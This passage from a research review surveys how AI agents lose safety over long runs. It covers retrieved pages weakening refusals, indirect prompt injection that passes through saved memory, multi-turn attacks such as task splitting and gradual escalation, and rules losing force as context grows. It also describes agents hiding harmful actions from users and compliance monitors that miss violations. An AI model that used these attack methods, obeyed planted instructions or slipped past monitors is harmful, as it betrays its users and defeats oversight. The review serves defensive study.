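The researchers also rewrote opposing pages, replacing the terms specific to the harmful topic but keeping the warnings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of starting with a refusal was 83% without a page, 18% with the original page and 65% with the rewritten one. The larger model showed the same pattern. This suggests that the topic, not the warnings, lowered refusals. Some of the recovery was likely whatever the new page's topic, because the test used only requests for which the original page had raised harm, and almost any other page would probably have raised it less. But an effect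 of topic would also explain why replacing each page with a 400-word summary, which keeps the topic, removed only about a third of the rise in harm.

Commercial models were more resistant. Opposing pages raised the harm scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.61. All of these models are now more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

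Each trial in the main experiment consisted of one fetch, from an address the researchers had chosen, followed by one answer. The study therefore shows only one link of the proposed loop, from a relevant page to a more harmful answer. Because the trials included no later queries, they can't show whether a page makes the next query more specific. A separate test measured how often models took the first step of the loop by choosing to retrieve when they had a harmful request and an optional tool. The rates ranged from 1% of requests for o4-mini to 85% for Qwen2.5-3B.

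### From one search to the next

The closest evidence on how one query affects the next comes from Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama models to search while answering factual questions, then gave them harmful requests. The trained Qwen model refused about as often as the original and tended to turn harmful requests into harmless searches. For example, when asked about money laundering, it looked up the legal consequences. As the loop would predict, a harmless first search didn't usually lead to harmful ones. By contrast, the trained Llama model with web search issued harmful queries in 57% of cases.

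The Qwen result changed when Yang and colleagues made the models search before they could refuse. In the money-laundering example, the original model ran one safe search and stopped, while the trained model ran three harmful searches about different stages of money laundering. The researchers also scored the safety of each of the first five queries, and the trained models did worse than the originals at all five positions.

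These models make harmful searches in series, but the first query was already harmful, so the queries didn't gradually shift from cautious to specific, as they would in the loop. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded correct answers, which favours queries that closely match the question and searching until an answer turns up. Yang and colleagues write that the retrieved text also biases the models' later reasoning. This may be true, but they did not test the loop directly by replacing the first set of results with neutral text and checking whether the second query changed.

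### Deep-research agents

Deep-research agents plan a project, run many searches and write a long report, so a loop would have more room to develop in them than in most other agents. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) put harmful questions to one such agent, WebThinker, and to its underlying model, QwQ-32B. The model alone failed to refuse 7% of the questions and the agent 49%, counting any answer without standard refusal phrases as a failure to refuse. When a judge model assessed the answers instead, the rates were 0% and 42%. Given a question about amphetamine, the model refused and gave a safety warning, while the agent wrote a detailed report.

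Much of this rise may not depend on a long run. Deep-research agents divide their work among roles such as planner, web explorer and writing assistant. Telling the model it had one of these roles raised the rate from 10% to between 13% and 22%. Giving it one of the smaller tasks the agent derives from a harmful question raised the rate to between 51% and 76%. A request for one part of a report looks more like normal professional work than the original question.

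Chen and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, one to detect refusal and one to detect harmful content, and used them to follow a run. While the model explored the web, its activity resembled its response to neutral material. When it acted as a research assistant, its activity was near the boundary between harmless and harmful. Its activity clearly indicated harmful content only when it wrote the report, and it still did not refuse.

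The collected material became more harmful over the run, although each step looked mild. This increase isn't necessarily compounding. If four searches each return one innocent-looking part of a dangerous set of instructions, the report that combines them is harmful even if the first search had no influence on the fourth. A monitor that judged each step separately could miss the danger whether or not the steps influenced each other.

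### Wrong data in every turn

The longest test of repeated retrieval concerns unsuitable financial advice rather than weakened refusals. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replayed 23-turn conversations with ten users through seven models, twice for each user. In one session, the tools returned correct data on ten stocks. In the other, they returned inverted risk ratings that made speculative stocks look safe, and headlines that supported those ratings. The corruption was deliberate and extreme, but a faulty data feed could mislead an agent in a similar way.

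With the corrupted data, the models recommended at least one stock too risky for the user in 65% to 93% of turns, compared with 46% to 78% in the clean sessions. The models never explicitly doubted the tools in any of the 1,563 corrupted turns. In 69 of the 70 runs, the first violation came in the first turn, without a gradual buildup. Violations were also common with clean data, so many of these first-turn violations would probably have happened without the corruption.

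Advice could stay bad for 23 turns either because the agent keeps receiving bad data or because early bad data has distorted its memory. Wu and colleagues could test these explanations separately because each turn began with a fresh context and a short memory of the user's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and latest recommendations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, corrupted data with a clean memory led to violations in 95% of turns, slightly more than the 93% when both were corrupted.

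A corrupt memory with clean data may have had little effect on which stocks the model recommended and in what order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the recommendations differed from those in the clean session by an average of 0.186, about half the difference in the full test, but repeating a clean session produced differences of 0.174 to 0.230 in the models accessed through an API. The difference between corrupted and clean sessions grew linearly as the share of corrupted turns rose from a quarter to all of them, as one would expect if each corrupted turn had a separate effect.

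*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the study with eight models, likewise concludes that memory does not drive the damage. It also reports that a check that flagged the corrupted data in at least 99% of turns did not make the advice any more suitable.

These results are evidence against compounding through a short memory, although errors in the memory built up over the session for one of the ten users. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that keeps all its earlier searches and answers in its context, because the tested agents started each turn without that history.

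### When further searches help

More searching can also correct an early mistake. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 17 models answer 300 harmless questions after adding one unreliable page, in some cases with hidden instructions, to the results of the first search. Any later searches returned only genuine results. GPT-4.1-mini did worst, giving unsafe answers to 90.5% of the questions in a setup that searched for the user's exact words and then answered. Setups that made better use of their searches were generally more resistant, as were models that reason before answering. The 90.5% overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers kept only questions on which such a page had already misled a baseline agent. In a test without planted pages, turning on search changed the yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting risky or unproven treatments.

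*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* measured recovery more directly. It took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, replaced one essential tool result with a faulty one, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across three models and 3,175 altered runs, the agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that were judged, mostly without mentioning the conflict. A lost refusal may be harder to repair than a false belief. Unaltered search results tend to contradict a false fact, but in the AgentREVEAL experiments, accurate and relevant pages often made the answer more harmful.

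## Planted instructions that act over several steps

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker writes a web page, an email or a contract draft to change what an agent does. The attacker is a third party, whereas a jailbreak normally comes from the user. The web pages in the AgentREVEAL experiments were different because nobody wrote them to weaken a model's refusals.

If the agent obeys a planted instruction once and then goes back to its task, the attack causes a single failure. It could cause more if the planted text, or a note based on it, also influences later steps.

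### Why a model can obey a document

Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023. It works because the office assistant's model reads the supplier's draft in the same stream of text as its instructions. The labels that give some messages more authority than others are also just tokens. Training a model to respect these labels makes it less likely to obey instructions in a document, but it still might.

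A model also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a tool result. If a colleague's email asks for comments by Friday, the assistant should take that into account. It has to judge whose instruction it is reading and whether following it serves the manager's request, and an attacker can try to mislead it. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that their strongest attacking model was better than weaker ones at making an unwanted tool call look like something the user's task required.

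Early tests used fixed attack texts. The most popular, the 2024 benchmark *AgentDojo*, has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. According to Kurakin and colleagues, such texts no longer worked on the newest models by mid-2025. Later that year, researchers let the attacker revise its text after each failure, which raised success rates against twelve defences from nearly 0% to over 90%.

### How often current models obey

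In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack also had to make the agent hide the harmful action from the user in its final reply. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably do worse with a single attempt.

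Attackers' successes rose roughly in proportion to their attempts throughout the competition. Even an agent that fails on only 0.5% of attempts therefore has little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

Kurakin and colleagues automated the attacker with sixteen agents that shared notes and made up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The agents always tried to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, so a model couldn't resist the attack just by recognising harm. The table shows how often the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded at least once.

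| Model under attack | Hijacked within 150 attempts | Hijacked within 320 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

These figures are much higher than the competition's, partly because one success in 320 attempts is enough and partly because the researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model. Still, the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and the open-weight models is large. If every attempt on Argon had the same chance of success, 13% after 150 attempts would become about 26% after 320. The actual figure was 34%, which suggests the attacking agents learned from their failures, although 100 scenarios are too few to be sure.

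An injection can also do damage without achieving the attacker's goal. On the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, attacks succeeded in 8.4% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 19.6% on average. But the share of user tasks the model completed fell from 75% to 53% under attack.

Resistance also depends on the type of planted instruction. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents. Against GPT-4o, 30% of attempts to override its instructions succeeded, as did every attempt to make it falsify the document. A supplier might therefore find it easier to make the office assistant misreport a clause than abandon its task. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more resistant, with 10.7% of all the attacks succeeding.

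### One planted sentence, from document to memory

Both the competition and the Google DeepMind study stop after the agent's next turn, so they measure only how often a planted instruction gets a first response. Suppose the supplier's draft contains a hidden sentence that presents sending marked-up copies to the supplier as normal procedure. In the office assistant's run, it could take effect in stages:

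1. The assistant opens the draft at step 3. The sentence is now in a tool result, and the model reads it again at every later step.
2. At step 40 the marked-up copy is ready, and for the first time the assistant could do what the sentence describes. It emails the copy to the supplier.
3. The context now also contains the assistant's own email, which could serve as an example for the next one.
4. At the end of the task, the assistant saves a note that this supplier receives marked-up copies.
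5. A week later, in a new context, it reads the note while working on another contract. The draft is gone, and nothing in the note shows that the idea came from the supplier.

By the last stage, the instruction has moved from a source the model has learned to distrust to one it normally relies on. This may matter a great deal, because *The Memory Trap* reports that models' own notes usually affected later behaviour more than raw transcripts did, even without an attacker. A summary written by the harness could also hide an instruction's origin.

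The attack can fail at any stage, but a saved note can take effect in any later session. Suppose the assistant has a 20% chance of writing the note, and each later session has a 50% chance of retrieving it and then a 40% chance of acting on it. The attack then has a 4% chance of succeeding in the next session and about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten sessions, close to the 20% chance that the note was written at all. If the risk is the same in every session, this growth is accumulation. But writing the note was also a deviation, and it raised the risk in every later session, so the whole sequence also meets the definition of compounding.

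In a review of jailbreaks against agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that evidence on attacks through memory is still limited. They also found that an agent's final answer can be safe even when its planning, memory or tool use is unsafe. The manager might read a good summary of the contract and never learn about the note.

### AgentLAB: attacks spread over many turns

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested longer attacks, using 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. An attacking model planned each attack and revised its text in response to what the agent did. Five types of attack appear in the results:

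- In intent hijacking, a malicious user talks the agent into a harmful task over several messages.
- In tool chaining, a malicious user asks for a series of tool calls that look harmless one at a time but together do harm.
- In task injection, content in the agent's surroundings leads it from the user's task to a harmful one through plausible steps in between.
- In objective drifting, such content gradually replaces the agent's goal, for instance by promoting a brand to an agent that should look for low prices.
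- In memory poisoning, such content plants false preferences, which the agent stores and retrieves when a harmful request arrives later.

| Attack success rate | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 73% | 0% | 5% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46% | 96% | 43% | 16% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 95% | 22% | 74% | 51% |
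| GPT-4o | 74% | 94% | 80% | 79% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53% | 90% | 87% | 67% | 35% |
| Qwen3 | 78% | 96% | 93% | 92% | 48% |

The paper gives GPT-5.1 an overall rate of about 70%, but the model's five rates average 60%. All six models are now at least a generation old.

Task injection never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but memory poisoning worked 39% of the time. So a model that resists an instruction in a document may still follow one that has passed through its memory. The 39% may overstate the effect of memory, though, because it includes any harmful requests that Claude would have carried out with a clean memory.

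Jiang and colleagues also compared task injection with a one-shot attack from AgentDojo. Task injection raised the success rate from 2% to 22% for GPT-5.1, from 51% to 87% for Llama 3.1 and from 63% to 80% for GPT-4o. It made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash (41% and 43%) and none to Claude, which resisted both attacks. They conclude that diverting an agent gradually works better than giving it a direct order.

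This comparison can't show that the early steps made the later ones more likely to succeed, because the one-shot attack was a fixed text, while the longer attack could adapt over several turns. Success against GPT-4o rose from 0% to about 80% as the limit on turns rose from zero to five, but each extra turn also gave the attacker another attempt. The attacker could also see the agent's actions and replies, whereas a supplier who has sent a contract draft would usually see neither.

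### What reminders and detectors changed

One defence in AgentLAB repeated the user's original request at every round. This cut the success rate of objective drifting attacks from 74% to 31% for GPT-5.1 and from 92% to 69% for Qwen3, but barely changed the success rate of task injection (22% to 21% for GPT-5.1 and 93% to 95% for Qwen3). This may be because task injection presents the harmful action as part of the user's request, so repeating the request doesn't contradict it.

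A separate classifier that looked for malicious instructions in tool results did much better against task injection, cutting the rate from 93% to 7% for Qwen3 and from 22% to 3% for GPT-5.1. But it was less effective against memory poisoning, where repeating the request worked better in five of the six models. For Claude, the classifier lowered the rate only from 39% to 33%, while repeating the request lowered it to 8%. The classifier may have been less effective here because a false preference looks like information about the user rather than an instruction.

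Safety reminders in the system prompt had a similar weakness, because a reminder to avoid harmful actions helps little when no single action looks harmful. They reduced intent hijacking of Claude from 27% to 7%, but tool chaining only from 73% to 58%.

### When jailbreak text stays in the context

A reminder can also arrive after manipulative text has entered the context but before the agent has acted on it. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jailbreak Context Lingers* with eight open-weight models on 192 workplace tasks. In one task, an airline clerk has to compile a report on aircraft defects, and the ticket also includes a request to mark a cargo-door defect as deferred before an engineer has signed for it. The policy in the system prompt forbids this.

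The researchers stopped each run before the forbidden action and continued it twice, once with a neutral reminder to review the remaining work and once with a safety reminder to check for harm and missing permissions, stop anything unsafe and carry on with legitimate work. The user's message contained a jailbreak text in half the runs and neutral text of matching length in the rest. The percentages below come from the paper's counts for tasks with a forbidden request.

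| Model | Broke policy after neutral reminder | Broke policy after safety reminder | Broke policy after both, jailbreak kept | Broke policy after both, jailbreak replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 88% | 92% | 82% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 34% | 23% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33% | 18% | 17% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 27% | 17% | 14% | 18% |
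| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 19% | 18% | 13% | 2% |

The safety reminder clearly reduced violations in five models. In Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, violations rose slightly, perhaps because the instruction to carry on with legitimate work also restarted runs that would otherwise have stalled. Mistral's total changed little because the reminder prevented 87 violations but led to 77 new ones. Wang and colleagues' three outcomes (rescue, persistent unsafe behaviour and disruption of harmless work) do not cover runs that became unsafe only after the reminder.

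The last two columns show that the jailbreak text clearly made only two of the eight models, Gemma-3-12B and Mistral, less responsive to the reminder. In most of the others, violations that persisted through both reminders were at least as common without the jailbreak text, so the forbidden request itself probably caused most of them. The title's claim that jailbreak context lingers therefore fits only those two models well.

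None of the agents had broken the policy before the reminder arrived, so the experiment doesn't test whether a first violation makes a second more likely. It does show how manipulative text can weaken a warning in some models.

### Splitting a harmful goal or building up to it

Tool chaining was the most successful attack against every model in AgentLAB. The attacker splits a harmful goal into steps that each look harmless. This decomposition doesn't need compounding, whereas amplification relies on the agent's compliance with one step making it more willing to take the next.

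Suppose an agent would carry out a harmful request 5% of the time. An attacker splits the request into four harmless-looking parts, and the agent accepts each part 95% of the time, regardless of what came before. The chance that it accepts all four is 0.95^4, or about 81%. Splitting the request makes the attack about 16 times as likely to work, even though the agent's behaviour doesn't change during the run.

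A researcher could distinguish decomposition from amplification through the context by giving the agent the last step in a fresh context. If the agent accepts it just as often, decomposition explains the result. If the agent accepts it only after completing the earlier steps, those steps must have influenced the agent. AgentLAB's tool chaining took place within one interaction, so it may have involved some of both. Amplification through the context is impossible when an attacker sends each part to a separate session and combines the results afterwards.

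The best evidence for amplification comes from jailbreaks of chat models. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 multi-turn methods, compared a direct harmful request with two longer conversations. In one, the attacker kept rephrasing the request, and in the other, the attacker began with safe, related topics and worked up to it. Against GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded 12% of the time, rephrasing 18% and gradual escalation 71%. Against three other models, rephrasing added 2 to 4 percentage points, while escalation added 39 to 62.

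A second experiment kept the number of turns fixed and varied the questions that came before the harmful request. Against Llama-3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions became steadily more harmful, compared with 46% when mild questions were repeated. For Gemma-2-9B the rates were 72% and 48%. But the two approaches tied on both Vicuna models and came within four points on Qwen2, so mild questions worked about as well against some weaker models. Li and colleagues conclude that the way an attacker organises a conversation matters, in addition to the amount of context it builds up.

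Some of the apparent advantage of multi-turn attacks comes from extra attempts. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five such attacks under equal limits on turns, retries and strategies, and some lost much of their advantage. Repeatedly sampling prompts from one fixed strategy could also do as well as more elaborate ways of generating new ones.

These results may not carry over to planted instructions. In a chat, the attacker writes every user message and can respond to each refusal. The supplier controls only one document among the mail and files, and the assistant may read it only once. Gradual escalation would be more practical if the assistant kept returning to a website or email thread that the attacker could update.

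## Safety rules that lose influence as the context grows

The office assistant can stop following the ban on outside email even when the ban stays in its context for the whole run. The usual explanation is that the rule gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the context grows.

### How a rule's share of attention can fall

Attention lets a language model use earlier text. Before writing each token, the model scores every earlier token by comparing it with the current position. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the weights always add up to 1. The model then uses the weights to average the information stored at those tokens. Each layer does this in many parallel units called attention heads.

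Attention weights add up to 1, so every new token takes some weight from the others. If all attention scores were equal, a system prompt of P tokens followed by t other tokens would receive P/(P + t) of the attention, the same as its share of the text. A 500-token system prompt would get 13.3% in a context of 3,750 tokens and 0.3% in one of 177,000.

Trained models do not score all tokens equally, so a rule can keep its share of attention if its tokens score higher than the rest. To hold 13.3% of the attention in the longer context, each system prompt token would need about 54 times the weight of an average other token, which is a score advantage of ln(54), or about 4. The advantage needed rises with the logarithm of the context's length, so any fixed advantage is eventually too small.

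### Instruction drift and split-softmax

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in chatbots. Two copies of a model talked to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. In every round, the researchers asked one copy a test question in place of the other copy's message, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the system prompt.

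In 200 eight-round conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each copy drifted significantly from its system prompt as the rounds went on. It also gradually adopted the other's instruction, which it could know only from the other's messages. The models in this study date from 2023, so current ones may drift more slowly or not at all.

Li and colleagues then tracked the share of attention that one head gave to the system prompt in 12 conversations. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the head had attended equally to every token, the share would have declined smoothly, whoever had written the new tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own text resembles what is already in its context, while another speaker adds new kinds of content. If agents work the same way, tool results would cause most of the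 drop in attention to the system prompt.

Their remedy, split-softmax, increases the system prompt's share while the model is running. If π is the share before the correction, the new share is

π′ = π^k, with k between 0 and 1.

The method multiplies the weight of each system prompt token by π^k/π and every other weight by (1 − π^k)/(1 − π), which keeps the total at 1. With π = 4% and k = 0.5, the system prompt's share rises from 4% to 20%. Each of its tokens gets five times its former weight, and every other token loses a sixth of its weight.

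Forcing a model to pay more attention to the system prompt makes it use the rest of its context less well. Li and colleagues therefore compared split-softmax with other remedies at settings that lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by the same amount. Overall, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as repeating the system prompt did, but repetition worked better late in a conversation. Split-softmax also requires access to the model's internals, which a company using a commercial model through an API doesn't have.

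### Why attention weight is not proof of cause

Li and colleagues point out that their measurements show only that drift and attention decay occurred together. They also measured drift in a 70-billion-parameter model and attention decay in a different model with 7 billion parameters. The success of split-softmax doesn't show that attention decay causes drift, since extra attention to an instruction would probably make a model follow it better whatever had caused the drift.

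A token can receive a lot of attention without having much influence. Trained models often give a large attention weight to the first token, which serves as an "attention sink" and carries little information. A rule can also influence the model while receiving little attention, because later tokens can absorb information from the rule and the model can attend to those tokens instead.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured influence more directly by giving a model two different prompts followed by the same text and comparing its internal states. The difference between the states shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the length of the shared text and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. At α = 0.6, ten times as much text leaves a quarter of the difference, whereas the prompt's share under equal attention would fall to a tenth.

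When Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens enough to cancel the dilution, this decay stopped, at least early in training. This is better evidence of a cause than a plot of attention weights because it tests the effect of changing attention. But the models were small, and the same text followed every prompt. A real agent writes part of its own context under the influence of its rules, so when the office assistant declines to email an outsider, its reply adds text to the context that reflects the rule.

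In another test on conversations, an attention boost that grew with the context made models follow instructions somewhat more, but so did a constant boost of the same average size. The models in Xiang's tests also became prone to echoing their instructions. Extra attention therefore seems to help, but dilution may not be the main reason models drift.

A simpler test is to block a model's access to an instruction and see whether its behaviour changes. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) uses this test to establish cause and treats attention profiles as only descriptive. Tests on agents also need to rule out imitation of past behaviour, which the goal-drift experiments by Arike and colleagues suggested matters more to drift than distance from the system prompt.

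### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models stop following some rules sooner than others, using 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, the model helped to debug a web application. At turn 2, it read a policy file with eight rules about the format of its answers, three of them requirements and five prohibitions. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a full report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule.

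Gamage's main result is that Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. The 73% and 33% figures cover only the prohibition on bullet points. The table shows how often Mistral followed each rule.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
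| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The two prohibitions that lost the most influence were against things a model does by habit in a technical report. The influence of the ban on one word hardly changed. How strongly a rule goes against habit may therefore matter more than whether it forbids or requires something.

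Gamage reports results for individual rules for only three other models. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule throughout. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, but it omitted the required audit tag from more than half of its reports at every depth. Nemotron's results showed no steady decline. Among the remaining models, GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5, so its failures can't be due to a long conversation.

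The opposite pattern appears in single responses. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a formatting rule and then added a second task to the same prompt. The models followed bans on certain words or on commas almost perfectly. Compliance fell most for requirements that apply at the end of a response, with DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase dropping by 50 percentage points. Each type of rule was tested with only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough, but they are evidence against a general rule that prohibitions are weaker than requirements.

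Rules that are harder to check than the ban on outside email may be the most fragile. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an agent that helps people reflect. In one study, 72% of replies kept to a two-sentence limit, but the agent did not follow instructions about its manner, such as not being too agreeable. It also drifted more as sessions went on.

Gamage attributes the difference between prohibitions and requirements mainly to attention, but also considers whether models imitate their earlier answers. An answer that includes the required incident number gives the model an example to follow, while an answer that correctly omits bullet points gives it no visible example. If Mistral breaks the rule and uses bullet points at turn 10, they are still in its context at turn 16, so part of the decline may be violations compounding through imitation. Gamage proposes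 separating the two causes by rewriting the earlier answers to obey every rule, but did not run this experiment.

### What the padding controls tested

To test whether extra text weakens the rules, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools (about 10,000 tokens) to the context. The share of trials in which the model broke a rule rose by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Neutral descriptions of similar length produced 38% of that increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. Most of the increase therefore came from the added text's content rather than its length, perhaps because plausible tools draw more of the model's attention than filler does.

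These controls did not include Mistral, so they can't explain its result. Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule also fell to 20% without the added tools. With them, compliance started lower, at 50%, but had reached the same 20% by turn 25.

### What a monitor can miss

At turn 13, Mistral included the incident number in every report but used forbidden bullet points in 63% of them. A monitor that checked only for the number would have shown perfect compliance. Such monitors are attractive because a required item is easy to search for and its absence is an obvious fault.

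Suppose the office assistant must put a case number on every email. A compliance dashboard that counts case numbers would show 100% even if half of the emails went to outside lawyers. To catch that violation, the dashboard would have to check each recipient's address.

Asking the assistant to repeat its rules wouldn't be enough either. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tests whether social pressure in an ordinary conversation can make a model stop following a constraint it still remembers. A model may correctly recite the ban on outside email and then make an exception for a friendly request from a lawyer.

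Gamage's rules concerned formatting, so it is still unknown how quickly a ban on disclosing information would fade. The model also read them in a file, which normally has less authority than a system prompt. A model may take more care over sending an email, which it can't undo, than over using bullet points, which are harmless.

### Refusal failures and the number of tool calls

Trained refusals may also weaken as tool results accumulate. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) studied 11 multimodal models, which read images and text. Each harmful request came with a picture. For example, a request might show a pickpocket and ask how to do what the person is doing. The models answered either directly or with tools that let them zoom in, label objects, read text in the image and run code.

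With tools, the average rate of failed refusals rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. Every model got worse, by between 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. This could be a single jump from adding tools, like those in earlier comparisons of models with and without them, so the researchers also sorted the results by the number of tool calls. Among requests that the same model had refused without tools, the failure rate was close to zero when the model made no tool call and rose steadily after one, two, and three or more.

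The models chose how many calls to make, so this pattern may not mean that risk grows during a run. A model that recognises a harmful request may refuse at once, while one that is inclined to help will investigate the picture. That inclination could cause both the tool calls and the failure. Keeping only the requests refused without tools also excludes those that a model refused only with tools. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests only without tools and 96 only with them. Assigning the number of calls at random would show more clearly whether risk grows during a run.

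The contents of the tool results seem to matter little. When the zoom tool secretly returned the original picture, the failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for a real zoom. This fits both the idea that extra material of any kind buries the request and the commitment bias that Nawal and colleagues proposed.

To test the first idea, Takehi and colleagues repeated the request at the end of the context. After a model had used tools and given its final answer, they discarded that answer, showed the model the original picture and question again, and had it respond without tools. The new message did not mention safety. Failures fell by an average of 7.6%. If that is a relative reduction, it is about three percentage points, or half of the increase seen with tools.

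The improvement is consistent across the models and benchmarks, but repeating the request is only one possible reason. The models also got a second chance to answer, and they could no longer call tools. A comparison in which they answered again without a repeat of the request would show how much of the improvement came from repeating it.

### When padding destroys competence

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of context length alone by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful and harmless tasks from AgentHarm. With random tokens after the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by about half according to the results section.

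Attention to safety fading with distance does not seem to fully explain the results, because it should have lowered refusals in both models. The models also became much worse at the tasks themselves. On harmless tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero, although Grok's context window is supposed to hold two million tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 percentage points.

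A long context can make an agent look safer by making it less capable, because harmful tasks take skill to complete. Suppose an agent refuses 20% of harmful tasks and completes 80% of the rest, so that it carries out 64% of them. If padding the context cuts its completion rate to 30% but doesn't change its refusal rate, it carries out only 24%. The agent is still just as willing to do harm, and the danger returns once someone shortens the context.

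Something similar happened to GPT-4.1-nano, whose score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value. Its ability on harmless tasks halved, and the share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, or by a factor of 0.63. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.63 gives 0.32, which is close to the observed third. On this rough calculation, lost ability accounts for more of the apparent gain in safety than the extra refusals do. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of those refusals.

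A model can also seem less safe in a long context because it has become less capable. To refuse, a model has to find the request among the padding, recognise the harm and write a sensible reply. A confused model may write nonsense instead, which lowers the refusal rate without helping anyone do harm. Grok's falling refusal rate is hard to interpret because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. Long-context tests therefore need to include harmless tasks of the same difficulty and count completed harmful tasks as well as refusals.

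The model also refused some requests only after it had begun using its tools. The office assistant, for example, might gather confidential clauses for an outsider and then decline to send them, which is better than sending them but worse than refusing at the start.

Padding did more damage when it came after the task description than before it. Tool results also come after the task description in an ordinary run, but they are usually relevant to the task and arrive gradually, so random tokens are a harsher test. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal found that success fell as the number of dependent steps grew. Padding lowered success on long tasks but did not make this decline significantly steeper.

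### Restating the rule during a run

If distance weakens a rule, the obvious remedy is to repeat it near the point where the agent needs it. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B exceeded its word limit on turns 2 and 3 of a conversation, then complied again on turn 4 when a reminder restated the limit.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to keep models in character across 1,200 conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder over 28 turns, and judges rated how strongly the symptoms showed. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22% to 27%. Specific corrections, written by a separate model based on how the character had changed, reduced it by 87%.

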